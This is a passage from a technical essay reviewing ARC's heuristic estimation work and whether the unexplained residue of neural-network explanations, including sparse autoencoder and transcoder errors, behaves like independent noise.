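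Suppose an event has a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Most batches of 5,695 samples won't contain the event, so sampling will usually give an estimate of zero. Occasionally a batch will contain it once, and the estimate will be 100 times the true probability. The root mean squared error is ten times the probability, which is worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation's error was under 30% of the probability. Cumulant propagation remained better than every alternative the researchers tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

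One of the alternatives used the samples to measure the mean and variance of the threshold's input, and assumed the input was Gaussian. This beat plain sampling, but most of its remaining error came from ignoring the cumulants of third order and above. Measuring the third-order cumulant from samples helped, and calculating it from the weights helped more. The Gaussian assumption discards dependencies that can matter a lot in the tail of a distribution, even in a random network.

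### What can't be left out

All these results depend on making an exception for dependencies in which the same neuron appears more than once. The covariance between two different neurons is of order 1/√n, so its square and cube are much smaller, and dropping them does little harm in a wide network. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

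The ReLU series from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose two neurons have variance 1 and a covariance of 1/16, which is typical at width 256. The first term of the series gives a covariance of 0.0156 after the ReLU, and the second adds only 0.0003, or 2%. For the variance of a single neuron, c = 1 and the first term gives 0.25, but the true variance after the ReLU is 0.34. The estimate is 27% too low, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error.

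Errors in the variances then spread to the averages, because a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average output of about 0.4σ. The next layer doesn't cancel these errors. It multiplies each variance by the square of a weight, which is never negative, so the variances add up. The covariances mostly cancel because each is multiplied by the product of two different weights, which is negative as often as positive.

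Wu and colleagues therefore made two adjustments. They handle terms with repeated neurons separately, by expanding powers of the activation function (its square, for instance, when they need a variance). When K is odd, they also track one extra number, a sum of next-order terms in which every neuron appears in pairs. These terms are larger than the others of that order, and leaving them out would spoil the accuracy. For mean propagation, the extra number is the total variance of the layer.

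To check that the adjustments were necessary, the researchers removed both (an ablation) and measured how much worse the method performed. The ablated method still included terms with repeated neurons, but it cut their series short in the same way as the others. It also stopped tracking the extra number. For mean propagation, this means assuming that every value entering an activation function has variance 1. The true variance in the first layer is about 2, so every average is already about 29% too low after the first ReLU.

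In networks with 4 hidden layers, the error of the full method fell as 1/n^K once the network was wide enough. The error of the ablated method levelled off as width increased, so the ablated method was no longer competitive with sampling. A single number per layer can determine whether the error keeps shrinking, as it does for mean propagation.

This is a limit on the presumption of independence. Two random weights are unrelated to each other, but a weight is always related to itself, as is a neuron's activation. The small circuit produced the same kind of error because both gates shared x₂. The 2022 version of mean propagation tracked only the means, as the ablated version does. ARC says it found the necessary details only after it made beating sampling its goal.

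Christiano and colleagues had already encountered a version of the problem in random graphs. They wanted to estimate the total weight of all tours that visit every point of a graph once, where a tour's weight is the product of its edge weights. In one method, they imagined picking edges at random, with heavier edges more likely, and presumed that two conditions were independent: that exactly one picked edge leaves each point, and exactly one arrives at each point. This worked well on many random graphs. But where a few edges were much heavier than the rest, it could do far worse than their crudest estimate, because picking the same heavy edge twice breaks both conditions. Allowing for repeats usually improved the estimate a lot.

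The permanent of a random matrix is still difficult to estimate, apparently for a similar reason. To calculate a permanent, you multiply one entry from each row and column, do this in every possible way, and add up the results. If the entries are +1 or −1 at random, any two of these products are uncorrelated, and it is trivial to do as well as sampling. If the entries are 0 or 1 at random, products that share entries are correlated. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, this was the one problem where the group's methods still did clearly worse than sampling.

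ARC's method roughly matched or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on two other problems. The first was counting the solutions to a random logical formula. The second was estimating the chance that every neuron in a single random ReLU layer is active on the same input. If the neurons were independent, that chance would be 1/2^k for k neurons. For this problem, the method adds the neurons one at a time and simplifies its result after each one. Because the remaining neurons are random in a known way, ARC can work out which details those neurons are likely to depend on and discard the rest. ARC treats all these cases as having no structure to point out, so the estimator needs no explanation beyond the random numbers themselves.

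The assumption may not work well, even with random weights, if a network uses those weights repeatedly. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, and ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder to analyze. It thinks interesting structure can arise by chance far more easily in these networks than in random MLPs.

### When a random network's outputs are nearly independent

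The starting figure of 256 bits for Hilton's circuit relied on a different independence assumption, that one circuit's outputs on different inputs are unrelated. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when the corresponding assumption holds for random neural networks. They fix the inputs and average over the weights, so their average is annealed.

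In a very wide random network, a neuron's values on two different inputs are close to jointly Gaussian, and their correlation determines how they are related. Dunbar and Aaronson scale the inputs and weights so that the variance stays at 1 from layer to layer. If the correlation at one layer is k, at the next it is

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²]

where σ is the activation function, z is a standard Gaussian and the a's are the coefficients of σ in Hermite polynomials. The first coefficient, a₀, is the average of σ(z). If it isn't zero, even two completely unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer.

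With ReLU, a₀ is about 0.4. Starting from a correlation of 0, the formula gives 0.32 after one layer, then 0.49, then 0.60, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. A deep ReLU network with random weights therefore responds in nearly the same way to every input of a given length. Subtracting 0.4 from the ReLU makes its average zero, and the correlation then falls with each layer, from 0.50 to 0.43 to 0.36. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation decays to zero if and only if the activation function is non-linear and has an average of zero. Tanh meets both conditions without adjustment. Their result excludes inputs that are multiples of one another, since a tanh network without bias terms always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs.

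Suppose an output neuron in a network with random weights is positive on all of 256 different inputs. Under the independence assumption, this carries 256 bits of surprise. That is a good approximation for a deep and very wide tanh network. In a sufficiently deep and wide ReLU network, however, the neuron's sign is nearly always the same for all the inputs, so the true figure is close to 1 bit.

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted networks that behave like random functions to study a conjecture of ARC's. The conjecture is a stricter version of the principle Hilton defends, because the reason for the coincidence must be a short explanation that a computer can check quickly. The checker must accept some explanation whenever a circuit has the unlikely property, but it may wrongly accept an explanation for at most 1% of random circuits. ARC stated the conjecture for random circuits whose steps can all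 be reversed. Dunbar and Aaronson instead propose networks with zero-average activation functions, and their rare property is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. Their theorem relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width may have to grow exponentially with depth.

### A first step away from random weights

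Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to train a network. They trained a "student" of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. At each step they calculated the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs from the weights alone, then adjusted the student's weights to reduce it. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, measuring the difference on 36 random inputs per step, which took a similar amount of arithmetic.

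Both students learned, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. The researchers suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random networks, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. They also note that the errors of cumulant propagation come from the terms it leaves out, and can push the student in the same direction step after step. Ordinary training draws new inputs at every step, so its errors are unrelated and tend to cancel.

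## What changes once the weights have been trained?

Wu and colleagues proved their guarantees only for random networks. Once training begins, each weight depends on the data and on all the other weights, because training adjusts them together to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network does its task. The presumption of independence may still give good estimates, but it needs a new justification.

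### The selection argument

There is a general reason to expect the assumption to fail:

1. Training selects weights for their joint effect on the loss.
2. A network has so many weights that their joint effect can be large even when each one contributes almost nothing.
3. Explainers look for structure in single weights or small groups of weights, and leave out whatever seems too small to matter.
4. The noise model assumes that the parts left out have no common direction, but training may have given them one.

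An explanation can therefore be badly wrong even though every omission looked harmless.

The first two premises follow from how gradient descent works. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent changes each weight by −ηgᵢ, where η is a small step size, so the loss changes by about

Σ gᵢ · (−ηgᵢ) = −η Σ gᵢ²

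A small gradient step changes the loss by approximately the sum of one term per weight, and none of these terms is positive. If we moved the weights the same distance in a random direction, about half the terms would be positive, and they would mostly cancel the negative ones. In a network with a million weights, a gradient step changes the loss about 1,000 times as much as a typical random step of the same length.

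The third premise depends on the explainer's method. Cumulant propagation, for example, mostly tracks low-order cumulants, which describe dependencies among small groups of neurons. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC considers a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer, where the first layer's weights stay random and training changes only the second. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even here, because the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest.

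For example, suppose the second layer learns to output the product of three independent Gaussian inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The output also has mean 0 and variance 1, and its third-order cumulant is zero, so its first three cumulants match those of a standard Gaussian. But its fourth power averages 27, compared with 3 for the Gaussian, so an estimator that ignored the fourth-order cumulant would badly underestimate how often the output is extreme.

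For this network, ARC plans to give the estimator "advice", its word for an explanation that an algorithm reads. The advice would list the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them while the network trains. The estimator would then have to sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

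The selection argument also predicts the direction of some errors. Training favours weights that lower the loss, so the unexplained parts should mostly help the network at its task, and treating them as noise should make the network look worse than it is. The argument gives no direction for errors in quantities that were not measured during training, such as the rate of a rare failure.

ARC gives an example in which a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explainer has established that the conditions are independent, the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. But if she has only presumed independence, and training has linked the conditions so that they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

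### How much selection can training do?

One reply is that training can't select for everything. If a random network has some property with probability p, then k bits of optimization, enough to pick the best of 2ᵏ candidates, can raise that probability to at most 2ᵏ × p. So 100 bits can raise a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to at most 2⁻⁵⁰. Training can explain a coincidence only if it selects strongly enough to make the coincidence plausible, and bits used for one coincidence aren't available for an unrelated one. In Hilton's circuit, the design fixed 23 of the 45 choices and left 22 random. A trained network might also keep much of its initial randomness.

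An extreme case from ARC shows how much error a given amount of selection can cause. Suppose every setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function whose outputs are 0 or 1, and training picks the function whose average output is furthest from one half. If there are a million possible inputs, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points around 50%. The most extreme of 2¹⁰⁰ such functions is more than 11 standard deviations away, at about 50.6% or 49.4%. An explainer who didn't know about the selection would guess 50%, and the squared error would be about 130 times that for an unselected function. This factor grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits of selection, which is 100 here.

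There is a limit to the error, but it may be too loose to help. The bits of optimization can't exceed the size of the weights, which is 16 million bits for a network with a million 16-bit weights. ARC considered letting its estimators run longer by a factor of the number of parameters, which would be exactly enough in the extreme case, but it doesn't expect that much computation to be feasible in practice. The limit also doesn't show where the selection went, and a few dozen bits could do a lot of harm if they all went into a relation that the explainer left out.

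I don't think either argument alone settles the matter. How much of a particular network still behaves like noise is an empirical question, and the closest studies use networks small enough for researchers to check the answer.

### Assuming the worst about the residue

A proof does not rely on the selection argument, because it allows for the worst effect the residue could have. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the downside of this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 weights, and on average they give the right answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

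Each of these transformers takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. The weight, called attention, increases by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by 1. For example, if the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, 50 gets about 77% of the attention. The transformer then copies whatever it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest number. The residue includes small effects from the order of the numbers, a direct path from the last number to the output, and many slight irregularities in the attention.

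Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablating whatever it leaves out. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of order on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so this part of the residue hardly matters. A proof requires what they call a "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained parts to the values that would reduce accuracy most. They tried 102 proof strategies on every transformer. The averages for four of them were:

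| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the transformer on every input, so it includes all of the residue. The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, checks only sequences that contain at most three different numbers. This is enough because attention takes an average, so if no single smaller number can make the transformer choose wrongly, no mixture of them can.

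The sub-cubic proof saves more computation by considering parts of the transformer separately and assuming the worst case for each. These worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose one part contributes 0 when some number is even and 10 when it is odd, while another contributes 10 when the number is even and 0 when it is odd. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. The refinement in the table moves the average of the second part into the first before taking any minimums, which gives the correct total of 10 in this example. Without the refinement, the guarantee falls by half.

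Assuming the worst case for the residue can make a guarantee almost useless even when the residue is harmless. The direct path from the last number to the output barely affects accuracy, but when the researchers approximated this path and used a crude bound on what the approximation missed, the guarantee fell to about 0.0003%, or some 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A better bound raised it to 63%.

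Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle to short proofs. The transformer's table of attention scores is the product of several smaller tables of weights. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, describes the product almost perfectly and is about 600 times as strong as the next. A proof can avoid multiplying the tables by approximating each one separately, but it must then assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

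A rough calculation explains the gap. Each entry in a product of these tables is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms contain unrelated errors of equal size, the total error is typically about √32, or 5.7, times a single error, and 32 times in the worst case. The worst case is therefore 5.7 times the typical case after one multiplication and about 180 times after three.

Gross and colleagues suspect that even when such errors don't compound, there is often no short, understandable reason why. They suggest replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case.

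Gabriel Wu, a visitor to ARC (not the Wu of the random-network paper), did this for the same model. His explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, and ARC reports that the explanation's estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are. This suggests that the effects of the unexplained parts mostly cancel or don't matter, as the noise model assumes.

However, this is a fairly easy test of the assumption. The cubic proof already came within five percentage points of the true accuracy, and a transformer that is right 99.92% of the time leaves little room for an estimate to be too low. If training did align the residue, it probably did so in favour of the right answer. It would be harder to estimate something that training didn't reward, or to get a good estimate from the explanations that take less compute, where assuming the worst lowers the result by 30 points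 or more.

### A network with ten weights

*AlgZoo* is ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. The smallest one that ARC analyses in detail has ten weights. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller one. It is recurrent, so it uses the same weights at each step, and it has two hidden ReLU neurons. It is wrong on about 1 input in 13,000.

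The method is easier to see in ARC's hand-built version, which is always right and in which every weight is +1 or −1. At each step, the first neuron computes the new input minus its own previous value plus the second neuron's previous value. The second neuron computes the negative of that sum, and ReLU changes negative results to zero. With inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. The final values encode the difference, 5 − 3 = 2, which shows that the first number is smaller.

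The trained network approximates this calculation. For inputs x₀ and x₁, the network's two outputs differ by a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network gives the right answer as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The mismatch slightly rotates the dividing line between the two answers, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This closely matches the measured rate.

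The explanation's 40 bits are made up as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions
- 22 bits for the two close matches, at 11 bits each

These facts determine the error rate almost exactly, so the surprise given the explanation is close to zero. The explanation leaves out only details of the weights that hardly affect the answer.

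This network also illustrates the selection argument on a very small scale. The near-equality of a₀ and a₁ is a relation between sums of products of several weights, so it can't be seen in any one weight. More than half of the 40 bits went into this relation. Suppose an explainer recorded only the facts behind the first 18 bits and treated the exact values as random. If she expected a₀ and a₁ to differ by 10%, she would estimate an error rate of about 1.5%, some 200 times too high. The noise model would make the network look worse at its task than it is, as the argument predicts.

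### A network with 432 weights

ARC's next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of that than it is for the first network.

The next network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to go through one by one, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. It found that the values of neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the pair's previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. With inputs 3, 1 and 5, the pair goes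 from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2).

Three more neurons build on this pair. Two of them track the largest number when one particular recent input is left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that gets 99% accuracy. That network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't simply be a copy of it. ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network.

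ARC has explained five of the neurons, which leaves 11 unexplained. It could isolate the five because they have few strong connections to the rest, but most of the other 11 have many. ARC's descriptions of the five are also approximate, because they treat weights close to 1 or 0 as exactly 1 or 0. ARC has not dealt with the resulting error, which matters more for the more complicated neurons.

Recurrence makes this error harder to treat as noise because the network applies the same weight repeatedly. If a weight is 1% too large and the network multiplies a value by it nine times in a row, the value ends up about 9% too large. Nine unrelated errors of 1% would typically add up to only 3%, so a noise model that drew a fresh error at each step would typically underestimate the total error.

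We could still calculate an accuracy by describing five neurons and treating the other 11 as random, but we would have little reason to trust it, because training selected all 16 to work together. ARC has not managed to turn its partial explanation into an adequate estimate, and says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

By contrast, Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100 on random networks with about 328,000 weights. The comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because the 432-weight network is also recurrent, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be hard. But it shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

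### Testing an estimate on noisy copies

A single accurate estimate doesn't prove much, because it could be luck, or the explainer could have measured the accuracy and written 95.3% into the explanation. ARC's test is to add random noise to the trained weights, enough to change the accuracy significantly, and use the method to estimate the altered network's accuracy. The tester squares the error, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the squared errors. Someone who always answers 95.3% will have a large average error.

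A method for estimating a network's accuracy has to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. If the accuracy is p, estimating it from N random inputs gives a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N. At 95.3% accuracy, 1,000 inputs give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a method that takes as much computation as 1,000 runs of the network needs an error at least that small.

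ARC used noisy copies to assess its estimates for the 32-weight network and recommends them for the 432-weight one because they take little compute. It says that training new networks from different random starting points is a better test, and it has released five more networks of the same design for this purpose.

The two tests could favour different methods. Noise added to the weights is random, so a method that assumes randomness has an advantage on that part of the altered network. The noise can also disrupt relations between weights that training tuned precisely, such as the 1-in-2,048 match in the ten-weight network. A method that overlooks such relations may look better on noisy copies than on newly trained networks, where those relations are intact.

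### Splitting the weights into structure and randomness

Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the noise assumption for the part of a trained network where it is true. An explainer would split the weights into a structured component, which training selected to lower the loss, and a random component. They compare this to Tao's "structure versus randomness" approach in mathematics, which separates an object such as the set of primes into a part with a describable pattern and a part that behaves randomly. They leave the details to future work.

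In one form ARC describes, the advice would specify a probability distribution over weights that is more structured than the one used before training, and the actual weights would look like a random draw from it. For one layer, it might specify a fixed pattern plus unrelated Gaussian noise of a certain size. In Hilton's circuit, the distribution would cover the 2²² circuits whose bottom half mirrors the top. This gives the explainer a reference class made for the particular network and compresses the weights, because the pattern no longer has to be described weight by weight.

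ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. Its counterexample is a network that begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights. Such a function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The weights might look random even though the function's output has an obvious pattern, such as 40 zeros at the start. A distribution that describes only the weights would miss this pattern, so the explanation would need to describe the output too. This is an extreme version of the selection argument, because the pattern depends on the weights jointly and may not show in any small group of them.

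Finding such weights by trial and error would take about a trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts. Someone who had watched the search would know why the output began with zeros, but someone who saw only the final weights might never find out. For a similar reason, Wu and colleagues think identifying the relevant structure in a trained network probably requires access to its training history.

Even with a complete record of training, subtracting the initial weights from the final ones doesn't cleanly separate structure from noise, because every update depends on the current weights and so the difference depends on the initial randomness. ARC wants an algorithm that runs alongside training and revises the advice after each gradient step, including which higher-order dependencies the estimator should track. It conjectures that this takes no more computation than training, up to a constant factor.

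The training history would also help when there is no structure to find. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that tracked this process could report that the network was selected for being unusual, but it might have no short way to prove this from the weights. The estimator would then have to use the report without checking it. ARC accepts this because it wants good accuracy on average over the randomness of training.

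In June 2026, an ARC researcher, giving his own view, described the plan as monitoring training to detect structure as it appears, then turning it into advice for an estimator. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director later that summer, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that researchers can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

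Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of trained networks exist. But he thinks there is a more than even chance that finding one is much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

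## Do the leftovers in large models behave like noise?

The recurrent networks that ARC studied, and the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, were small enough for researchers to compare an explanation with the whole network. Nobody can do this for a language model with billions of weights. But if the residue of an explanation really is noise, three things should follow, and researchers can test them without understanding the residue:

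- Knowing the input should not help anyone predict the residue.
- The residue should affect the output about as much as random error of the same size.
- Replacing the residue with a random draw should leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

Most of the tests so far have used open models with at most 9 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

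A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that approximates this list, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how much of each direction to use, and its decoder adds them up to give a reconstruction, Sae(x). The SAE is trained to keep the reconstruction close to x while using few directions.

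A typical SAE for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, has about 16,000 directions and uses around 60 of them for each token. Researchers label the directions, often called features, by looking at the text that activates them. For example, one feature might respond to plural subjects.

The reconstruction is never exact, and whatever remains is the error:

error = x − Sae(x)

Here Sae(x) is the explained part and the error is the residue. The error is as deterministic as the rest of the network, so treating it as noise means assuming only that it has no simple relation to the input or to the features the SAE used.

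### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well the error can be predicted by a linear rule, which computes each number in its prediction as a weighted sum of the numbers in x. They collected about 247,000 activations from each model (two sizes of Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), fitted the rule on 150,000 and checked it on the rest. They measured its success with R², the share of the variation in the error that the prediction accounts for.

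For the error itself, R² ranged from 15% to 72% and was often around half. Pure noise could give the same result, so an R² of 50% doesn't show that half of the error is something other than noise. The activation x contains the error, so x always carries some information about it. Suppose independent noise makes up 20% of the variance of x, and both the noise and the explained part are spread evenly over all directions. The best linear guess at the noise is then 0.2x, and its R² is 20%. If the noise instead occupies directions that the explained part never uses, a linear rule can recover it exactly from x, and R² is 100%.

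So this R² mainly shows which directions the error lies in. If the error were evenly spread noise, the predicted error would point the same way as x, with a cosine similarity of 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5, so the error favours particular directions. They ran this check for a different reason, to make sure that the rule did more than correct the SAE's tendency to make its reconstructions about 10% too short.

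The size of the error is a better test. Suppose the error is independent of the explained part, and every possible error is as likely as its opposite. An error and its opposite have the same length but shift x in opposite directions, so no linear rule could predict the squared length from x, and R² would be about zero. Engels and colleagues report an R² of 70% to 95% in most layers, with lower values in the first and last few. In later layers, simpler predictors, such as the current token or the length of x, did much worse. A noise model of the error therefore needs at least a variance that depends on the input.

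Larger SAEs also have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by one constant predicts those of a larger SAE well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports a similar pattern across different tools. It introduces Lorsa, a method for breaking attention layers into simpler parts. On about 10,000 tokens, the sizes of Lorsa's errors correlated with those of an SAE's errors. This suggests that some tokens are hard to explain regardless of the tool, but the correlation could also come from an assumption built into both tools, that a few features at a time are enough.

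*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that text unlike the usual data needed more SAE features to describe and often left a larger error. Someone who measured the noise on ordinary text would therefore underestimate it on unfamiliar inputs, where a model is most likely to behave unexpectedly.

### Missing features, or mistakes by the SAE?

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that a linear rule can't predict "nonlinear error." In the middle layers of both Gemma models, when the dictionary grew but the SAE used the same number of features per token, the linear part shrank and the nonlinear part hardly changed. If this continues, some error will remain however large the dictionary becomes. In earlier measurements, the total error had also seemed to level off above zero.

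The nonlinear error is the natural candidate for noise, and it behaves slightly more like noise than the linear error does. Its size is harder to predict from x. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. An automated test also rated the nonlinear SAE's features about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

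Leaving out the nonlinear error also makes the model's predictions worse. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The outputs of SAEs trained on earlier components of the model also predicted 6% to 10% of the total error. They would have predicted none of it if the error were independent noise.

More recent work suggests that the error has several sources. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On such text, these SAEs made smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs, and a linear rule was worse at predicting both the errors and their size. Much of the predictable error in a general-purpose SAE may therefore be ordinary features that the dictionary had no room for. The error left in the same model can also be more or less noise-like, depending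 on how good the explanation is.

Some structure may not suit a sparse dictionary. A few SAE features are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested whether these dense features are artefacts of training by removing their directions from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, and neither did training for longer. So the activations contain dense structure, which an SAE limited to a few features per token can't represent efficiently.

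The SAE may also add errors of its own. The published version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* postulates such an "introduced error". A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adds that some dictionary entries never activate. It also warns that researchers have used "dark matter", the popular name for SAE error, for several different quantities. According to the review, why the error levels off is still unresolved.

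### Comparing the error with random error of the same size

If the error is noise, replacing x with its reconstruction should disturb the model about as much as moving x the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on 2 million tokens with GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 numbers per token. He measured the disturbance by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. The reconstruction caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random move did, depending on the layer.

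The reconstruction errors might have been adding up across tokens while the random moves cancelled out. Gurnee tested this by changing only one token in each sequence. The divergence was smaller, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much as the random move. He concluded that SAE errors are systematic, not random.

But Gurnee's random moves were equally likely to go in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the model's output responds to only 77 of the 768 directions. A random move puts about a tenth of its squared length into those 77. The KL divergence from a small change grows in proportion to its squared length, so an error would reproduce Gurnee's ratios if it put 22% to 45% of its squared length into the 77 directions, even if it didn't favor any particular ones among them.

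Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with more realistic noise. They generated random activations with the same averages and covariances as real ones, and moved x along the difference between two of them. The damage was generally much closer to that of the SAE error, and nearly the same at layer 6. The match varied considerably between layers, and they did not establish why.

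Gurnee's result counts against one noise model, in which all directions are equal. A noise model with the right covariances predicts the average damage fairly well, at least in some layers. This doesn't show that the error is random, because an error related to the input can do the same average damage as one that isn't.

How the explainer is trained can also change how much damage the residue does. Ordinary SAE training minimises the length of the error, while end-to-end training minimises the change in the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim took errors from end-to-end SAEs and scaled them to different lengths. The errors did little damage up to a length of about 50, and then the damage rose sharply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. This residue looks safer than noise because the SAE was trained to make it harmless at its usual size, so an estimate based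 on errors of that size could be badly wrong for larger ones.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Researchers also use feature dictionaries to trace how a model arrives at an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, does this by replacing part of each layer with a transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses only a few features at a time, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given. The method produces an attribution graph for each prompt, which shows how strongly each feature affects later features and the output.

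The transcoder only approximates the original model. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, the largest version picks the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. To make the graph match the original exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which hold the difference between each layer's true output and the transcoder's. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, because the graph doesn't show how the model computed it.

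An error node holds the true error for a given prompt, so the explainer doesn't need to model the error as noise or assume anything else about it. However, part of the explanation is then a list of unexplained numbers, and every new prompt needs a new list.

Researchers also make this assumption when they change a feature to see what happens. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), researchers inserted SAEs after all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, giving 425,984 features. They wrote each activation as decode(a) + e, where a lists the strengths of the features and e is the error. A researcher who changes a but leaves e alone is assuming that e would have stayed the same, which is the presumption of independence.

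Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them for a simplified graph. "Completeness" is the share of influence on the graph's nodes that comes directly from the features kept in it, and "replacement" is the share of influence that runs from input to output through those features. The two scores can differ a lot. If every node gets 80% of its influence from features and 20% from errors, completeness is 80%, but only 51% of the influence (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) can be traced back through three steps without reaching an error node.

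Simplifying the graph leaves out more. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced at most the 7,500 most influential features, then displayed only enough nodes to cover 80% of the total influence. *DifFRACT* (2026) separately records what the transcoder failed to capture and the features it captured but that seemed too minor to trace. Tracing more features could explain the minor ones, but not the transcoder's errors.

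At least one project has treated the errors as a source of information. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives a classifier the total and average influence of the error nodes, among many other measurements, to help it detect faulty steps in a model's reasoning. Including the error measurements would be pointless if the errors were unrelated to what the model was reasoning about.

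### Replacing the residue

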